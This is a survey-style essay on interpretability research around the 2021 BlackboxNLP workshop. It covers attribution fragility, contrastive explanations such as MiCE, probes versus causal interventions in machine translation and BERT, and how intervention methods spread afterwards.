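Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, tested how much explanations change when words are replaced with near-synonyms, a test that doesn't require people to give their reasons. They kept only versions that the model gave the same label, and chose the one whose explanation had changed most. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a sometimes exasperating film" and then "a sometimes exasperating flick", and the model labelled all three negative.

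"Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing" tests how changing a few words in a text affects explanations from integrated gradients and LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the predictions for them. The paper ranks the words by their scores in each explanation and correlates the two rankings, so that identical rankings give 1. With fewer than 10% of the words changed, the correlation fell by more than 20% on average.

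The table shows the correlations for integrated gradients on short film reviews. The last column is the control, in which Sinha and colleagues picked a version at random instead of the one whose explanation changed the most.

| Model | Words changed | Most altered explanation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT | 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
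| RoBERTa | under 10% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| BERT trained to resist attacks | under 10% | 0.53 | 0.73 |

At the lowest level of change, ordinary word swaps, made without searching for damaging ones, therefore account for more than half of the drop for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Training BERT to resist attacks on its predictions did not make its explanations more stable.

An explanation that changes when the text is reworded may still be faithful, because the model may have treated the new wording differently. DistilBERT's average confidence in its label fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps, which suggests that its processing had changed. But RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 0.98, and its explanations were about as unstable as DistilBERT's at the lowest level of change. A user who sees two different explanations can't tell whether the model or the explanation method caused the difference.

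### Marasović's case for contrastive explanations

Ana Marasović's invited talk, *Contrastive Explanations of NLP Models* (2021), proposed asking why a model made one prediction rather than another. Underline lists it among the conference's workshop talks, and her slides are on her website.

The argument draws on Tim Miller's 2019 review of how social scientists understand explanation. Attribution methods are usually meant to find every input that caused a decision. People instead select a few causes, because the full chain is too long to follow and most of it doesn't interest the listener. They also explain by contrast. A question such as "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is an alternative the listener has in mind.

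Marasović's example was a woman who received a credit limit 20 times lower than expected. She filed joint tax returns, had been married for a long time and lived in a state where spouses share property. A list of such facts doesn't help her, because she wants to know what in the application would have to change for her to get the higher limit, and whether that is her sex. Marasović added that people tend to attribute human traits to AI models, and so expect the kind of explanations they would give each other.

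Almost all the recent papers on the subject cited Miller, but Marasović found that they were building different things, and sorted them into three families:

- **Contrastive editing** changes the input until the model gives the other answer.
- **Free-text explanations** state the contrast in words. One method fills in templates such as "P is ___ while Q is ___", which might produce "Baking twine is used in baking while fishing line is used in fishing".
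- **Contrastive representations** isolate the part of a model's internal numbers that separates the two answers.

### How MiCE finds a small edit

The talk's main example of editing was MiCE, from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021). It uses a second model, the editor, to rewrite the text. Ross and colleagues first train the editor, a version of Google's T5, to fill gaps in a text given the text's label. It learns, for example, which words fit a gap in a positive review.

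Suppose that the model has labelled a film review negative, and the review includes the words "one of the worst" and "a totally dull story". To explain why the label is not positive, MiCE works as follows:

1. It puts the label "positive" in front of the review, as an instruction to the editor.
2. It ranks the words by the size of their gradients in the model under study.
3. It masks the top 27.5% of them, leaving gaps such as "a totally ___ story".
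4. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the model under study gives each new review a probability of being positive.
5. If one of the new reviews changes the label, MiCE halves the share of masked words to 13.75%. If none does, it raises the share to 41.25%. It tries four shares in all, and never masks more than 55%.
6. It keeps the three candidates with the highest probability of "positive". If none has changed the label, it edits those three again, for up to two more rounds.

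A single explanation can require up to 420 candidates (60 in the first round and 180 in each later round). The search took about 15 seconds on average for film reviews.

MiCE changed the label of every film review in the test, altering 17.3% of the words on average. It succeeded on 99.2% of newsgroup posts, altering 26.1%, and on 91.5% of multiple-choice reading questions, altering 33.1%. Using gradients to choose the gaps for training the editor helped keep the edits small, even though gradients may be flawed as explanations. When Ross and colleagues chose the gaps at random instead, the average edit to a film review grew to 25.7% of the words.

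An edit of this kind is easier to check than an attribution, because anyone can run the model on the edited text and confirm that the answer changes. But other edits could also change the answer, and the search may not find the smallest one. Very small edits are more informative, because it is hard to tell which change mattered when a third of the words are different. Marasović suggested taking the edits to film reviews that altered at most 5% of the words and looking for words that MiCE added or removed unusually often. This could test a suspicion that the model relied heavily on numerical ratings in the text.

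### Causal and contrastive interventions

For the third family, Marasović drew on *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a model predicts that one sentence follows from another, and a researcher suspects it did so because the sentences share many words. To address "Why P?", the researcher uses a causal intervention to remove the information about shared words from the model's representation, then records how the scores of the possible answers change.

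Removing information about shared words from a model's representation may not explain why the model preferred one answer to another. If the removal lowers the score for "follows" from 5 to 3 and the score for "contradicts" from 4 to 2, shared words affected the score for "follows", but the gap between the two answers is still 1. The contrastive intervention of Jacovi and colleagues therefore first reduces the representation to the features that the model uses to tell the two answers apart, and then removes the information about shared words. If the scores now change, shared words helped the model choose between those two answers.

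Marasović said that researchers were not testing whether people understood contrastive explanations more easily, and that there was "no convincing evidence" that explanations of single predictions helped people who use language technology. One reason was that many studies used tasks that people don't need help with, such as answering common-sense questions. Marasović recommended starting from a real use, such as a journalist checking facts, and measuring whether explanations made the work faster without making it less accurate.

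### Attributions and rationales in 2026

Researchers in 2026 do not generally accept attributions or plausible written reasons as accurate accounts of a language model without further tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies a weakness in each of the main kinds of attribution. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, which may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. Methods that remove words can give the model inputs unlike any in its training.

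*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares attributions for internal features of GPT-2 with direct interventions on those features. It also tests whether attributions can locate a known change in a sentence's sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.79 for changes that added sentiment but only 0.52 for changes that removed it.

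Modern models can also write fluent explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that these explanations are faithful; one is that asking for an explanation can change the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents a more optimistic view and proposes a test based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs.

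In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied a test of this kind to attributions and self-explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

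| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word, by attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, by attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Scores for single words, the kind most of the 2021 studies examined, were almost useless for predicting a model's answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers, and an average of 18.2 points when Hong and Roth used it to predict the answers of the other two models.

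## Interventions, and whether 2021 was a turning point

A probe can recover a fact that the model itself never uses. Take a representation of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, where h₁ is 1 for a feminine noun and −1 for a masculine one, and suppose that the rest of the network computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 3 × h₂

A probe can read the gender from h₁ without error, but no change to h₁ will alter the output. Real networks probably hold much unused information like this, because attention mixes each word's representation with those of other words whether or not later layers use the result. Changing h₁ and observing the output would show whether the network uses the information, and a few of the workshop's 2021 papers did something similar.

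### How gender passes from French to English

The clearest case is from Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, who used probes and an intervention on the same network. The French word *son* can mean "his", "her" or "its", because its form doesn't depend on the owner's gender. An English translation usually has to choose. All the test sentences follow one pattern:

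- French: [*le*, *la* or *l'*] [job title] *a terminé son travail.*
- English: The [job title] has finished [his or her] work.

A full list of French job titles gave 3,394 sentences, half masculine and half feminine. In most, the article, the noun or both show the gender. In 272 sentences neither does (*l'illusionniste*, "the illusionist"), so even a perfect system would have to guess on those and would match about 96% of all the labels on average.

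Wisniewski and colleagues considered three pathways by which the gender could reach the English pronoun:

- **Directly from the French subject.** The decoder, the part of the system that writes the English, attends to the French job title when it produces the pronoun.
- **Through the English noun.** The representation of "writer" may carry the gender of *rédactrice*, although the English word doesn't show it.
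- **Through *son*.** The encoder, which reads the French, may add the subject's gender to its representation of *son*, and the decoder may take it from there.

The three can also work together.

The researchers trained their own translation system rather than using BERT. It was a transformer with 76.6 million parameters, trained on 4.8 million sentence pairs. It produced the right pronoun in only 52.4% of cases (78.5% for masculine subjects and 26.3% for feminine ones). Even when both the article and the noun were feminine, it wrote "her" in 33.3% of translations, "his" in 18.5% and neither in the rest. The European Commission's translation system got 90.9% right on the same sentences.

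Rare words explain part of the failure. The system was right 68.7% of the time when the job title was a single token in its vocabulary, but 45.2% when it had to split the title into four or more pieces. The training data was also skewed towards men, with *son* matched to "his" about three times as often as to "her".

The gender was nevertheless easy to find inside the network. Probes on the first English word, "the", recovered it with 88% to 92% accuracy, depending on the layer, although "the" does not vary with gender. In French, accuracy for *son* rose from 81% in the first layer to about 90% in the last three. Even the full stop reached 86% in the last layer. Probes trained on random labels stayed near 50%.

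Wisniewski and colleagues tested whether the decoder used the gender stored in *son* by replacing only that word's representation at the output of the encoder. The feminine replacement came from a sentence about a female pharmacist and the masculine one from a sentence about a postman, both of which the system had translated correctly. The neutral one was the average over the whole test set. The table shows the percentage of translations with each pronoun.

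| Replacement for *son* | her | his | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.1 | 29.5 |
| Feminine | 17.3 | 56.8 | 25.9 |
| Neutral | 13.2 | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Masculine | 13.8 | 57.0 | 29.2 |

The feminine replacement raised the share of translations containing "her" by 3.9 percentage points, and the other two replacements had almost no effect. The feminine replacement should have produced "her" in a large share of the translations if most of the gender information had passed through *son*. The choice of pronoun therefore hardly depended on the gender information in *son*, even though a probe could read it there nine times out of ten.

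The decoder may still use that information a little, or when nothing else is available. The probes had detected the gender in all the other French words tested, and the intervention left those words unchanged.

### A second attempt with finer measurements

The same team returned to the question in a French journal article. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*, made the system score the correct English sentence instead of writing its own, so mistranslated job titles no longer got in the way. For each job title that shows its gender, they calculated

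r = 1 − P(his | feminine subject) / P(his | masculine subject)

The value of r is 0 if the subject's gender makes no difference to the probability of "his", and close to 1 if a feminine subject reduces that probability almost to zero. The average was 0.46, so a feminine subject made "his" roughly half as likely.

They then tried three interventions:

- Averaging the masculine and feminine versions of *son* at the encoder's output moved the median of r from 0.558 to 0.559.
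- Averaging the two versions of the job title, again at the encoder's output, moved it to 0.549.
- Replacing *son* at the input with the symbol for an unknown word lowered it from 0.56 to 0.34. This is harder to interpret, because it removes the meaning of *son* as well, and the decoder may then no longer expect a possessive at all.

Wisniewski and colleagues tentatively suggested that most of the imbalance between "his" and "her" comes from associations between English words in the training data. That could explain why the system prefers "his" overall, but not why r is well above 0, because the English words before the pronoun are usually the same for both genders and only the French differs. A likelier reason for the small effects is that several French words carry the gender, so neutralising one leaves the others to supply it. Neutralising all of them at once would test this.

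### Removing layers

An intervention can also remove part of a model. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) first used a similarity score to compare the layers of fine-tuned models on twelve tasks. In RoBERTa and in ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer), the later layers were very similar to each other and quite unlike the earlier ones. This suggested that the last few layers added little.

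They checked by skipping those layers and passing an earlier layer's representation straight to the final classifier. Without its top four layers and with no further training, RoBERTa still labelled 95.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, against 96.1% for the full model.

ELECTRA's later layers were not similar in this way, and its performance collapsed when Phang and colleagues removed almost any of them. Retraining the classifier helped, but scores still fell quickly after they removed one or two layers. This fits with Fayyaz and colleagues' finding that ELECTRA keeps more linguistic information in its last layer than BERT or XLNet. Phang and colleagues did not run the experiment on BERT.

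### Freezing parts before training

In *Not all parameters are born equal*, a paper in the 2021 volume, Bogoychev (2020) intervened before training instead of after it. A transformer has three main groups of parameters: the embeddings, which turn words into numbers and back; the attention layers; and the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. Bogoychev set one or two of these groups to random values, froze them, and trained the rest.

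The table shows results for Turkish–English translation and an English language model. The first column of scores is BLEU, where higher is better. The second is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Parts allowed to learn | Translation (BLEU) | Language model (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 37.4 |
| All but embeddings | 22.6 | 118.4 |
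| All but attention | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| All but feed-forward | 23.2 | 50.3 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 209.3 |
| Feed-forward only | 20.8 | 157.3 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 131.7 |

The translation system lost at most 2 BLEU points when any one group stayed random. Embeddings mattered least for translation and most for the language model, so a ranking of the groups on one task doesn't carry over to another. Freezing a group usually hurt performance more in smaller translation systems, presumably because the other groups had less capacity to compensate.

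Bogoychev concluded that attention and feed-forward layers can largely substitute for each other. The experiment shows what a network can learn to do without, but because the remaining parts could adapt throughout training, it doesn't show what an ordinary trained network relies on. Randomising the attention layers of an already trained translation system would almost certainly ruin it.

### Making multilingual BERT forget languages

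In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) studied a version of BERT trained on many languages. Such a model can learn a task from English examples and then perform it in other languages. They asked whether it would do this better if a text's language could no longer be identified from the model's representations.

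They fine-tuned the model on English and tested it on part-of-speech labelling in 33 languages and on inference in 15. A separate classifier predicted the language from the model's representations. Scores are averages over the classes, from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning for part-of-speech labelling cut the classifier's score on Wikipedia text from 59.3 to 0.5. Fine-tuning for inference left it at 97.

They then trained the model to unlearn which language its input was in during fine-tuning. In one of their two methods, gradient reversal, a classifier learns to identify the language while the model receives the classifier's training signal with the sign flipped, so the updates push the model towards making the language harder to identify. This worked on the inference model, where the classifier's score fell from 97.2 to 1.5. But the inference score also fell, from 66.3 to 62.2, and the part-of-speech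 labelling score fell from 59.6 to 53.5. The second method lowered both task scores too.

Tanti and colleagues concluded that ordinary fine-tuning already reorganises the model in a useful way and that forced unlearning interferes with this. However, according to the paper's appendix, the unlearning runs adjusted the model in steps 10 to 100 times smaller than ordinary fine-tuning did, which alone could have lowered the task scores. The near-zero language scores are also odd, because random guessing among 33 languages would score about 3. The classifier was probably naming the same language almost every time, and its own training may have failed.

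### How many papers used interventions

These four papers were a small part of the workshop. The next table sorts the 43 archival papers by the method behind each paper's main finding, based on the abstracts printed in the *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks*. Each paper counts once. A paper counts as an intervention study if it changed a model's internal values, parts or training to learn what the model depends on. Changes to the input alone don't count, because most behavioural tests and many attribution methods also change the input. If an abstract gives equal weight to an intervention and another method, the paper counts as an intervention study.

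| Main method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Probes and other analyses of representations | 13 |
| Behavioural tests | 12 |
| Attribution and other explanations of predictions | 6 |
| Interventions | 3 |
| New models, training methods, attacks and other work | 9 |

Wisniewski, Bogoychev and Tanti and their colleagues carried out the three intervention studies. Phang and colleagues fall in the first row because they removed layers to check a result about similarity. Several other papers are hard to place, and another reader might put two or three of them in different rows, but no reasonable sorting would make interventions a leading method in 2021. Only Wisniewski and colleagues replaced a representation while a model was processing a sentence, which is what researchers now usually mean by a causal intervention.

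### Interventions at the 2018 and 2020 workshops

The workshop had already featured an intervention in its best paper of 2018, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues). The researchers paused an LSTM when it reached the subject of a sentence and used a probe to predict, from the network's internal values, whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then adjusted those values slightly to bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct answer, and let the network read on.

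The LSTM's preference for the correct verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. The first gain is only three more correct answers, because the test had just 41 natural sentences. The second is 18 more out of 369. Still, changing the information the probe had found changed the output, which gave Giulianelli and colleagues evidence that the network used that information.

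*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), a paper at the 2020 workshop, was more ambitious than anything in the 2021 volume. It tested whether BERT follows a simple algorithm that finds the relation between two words and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". For example, "dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance".

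BERT trained on a standard inference dataset got 94.4% of the examples without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. Further fine-tuning on negated sentences raised accuracy on the examples with "not" to 90.0%, even for words it had not seen negated in that training. Probes then found the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 places the researchers examined inside BERT, which gave them little idea of which place mattered.

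They therefore copied the representation at one place from one example to another. If BERT follows the algorithm and stores the relation there, its answer should flip when the two examples have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise. At the most promising place, in the third layer, they tried every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. They found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which every swap gave the result the algorithm predicts. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸.

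The largest group contains less than 4% of the examples, so BERT matched the algorithm only in part, as the title says. Geiger and colleagues examined only one place exhaustively and did not search for the largest possible groups, so the match could be more extensive than they found.

Amil Merchant and colleagues had already frozen and dropped layers of BERT in another 2020 workshop paper, which Phang and colleagues cite.

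### Causal methods outside the workshop

Much of the work on causal methods appeared elsewhere. In 2020, Jesse Vig, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This method measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component, such as a neuron, and it inspired the intervention of Wisniewski and colleagues. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues published amnesic probing, which removes a property such as part of speech from a model's representations and measures how the model's predictions change. The same year, Geiger, Potts and two other colleagues set out causal abstraction, which developed the swaps of the 2020 paper into a formal account of when a network implements a simpler algorithm.

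### Was 2021 the start?

The best argument that 2021 was a turning point is that interventions appeared in several parts of the programme at once. Besides the four papers, Ana Marasović's invited talk presented causal and contrastive interventions to the whole workshop. Wisniewski and colleagues also described their method as causal, and showed in a single paper how much the results of a probe and an intervention can differ.

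The case against 2021 as a turning point is stronger. In its first year, the workshop gave its top prize to a paper that included an intervention, and the most thorough intervention study of the first four editions appeared in 2020. The 2021 call for papers did not mention causal methods, and three intervention studies out of 43 are too few to count as a shift.

The shift to interventions came after 2021. At the 2023 workshop, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. They used directions found by simple probes to edit its internal record of the board, and the moves it predicted changed accordingly. In 2025 the workshop ran a shared task, a competition on common data, in which teams had to find the components of a language model that carry out a task or the places where it stores a particular variable. The second part relied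 on swaps like those of Geiger and colleagues. By then the workshop was using interventions as a standard for judging other methods, but identifying the year they became common would require a count of every volume since 2022.
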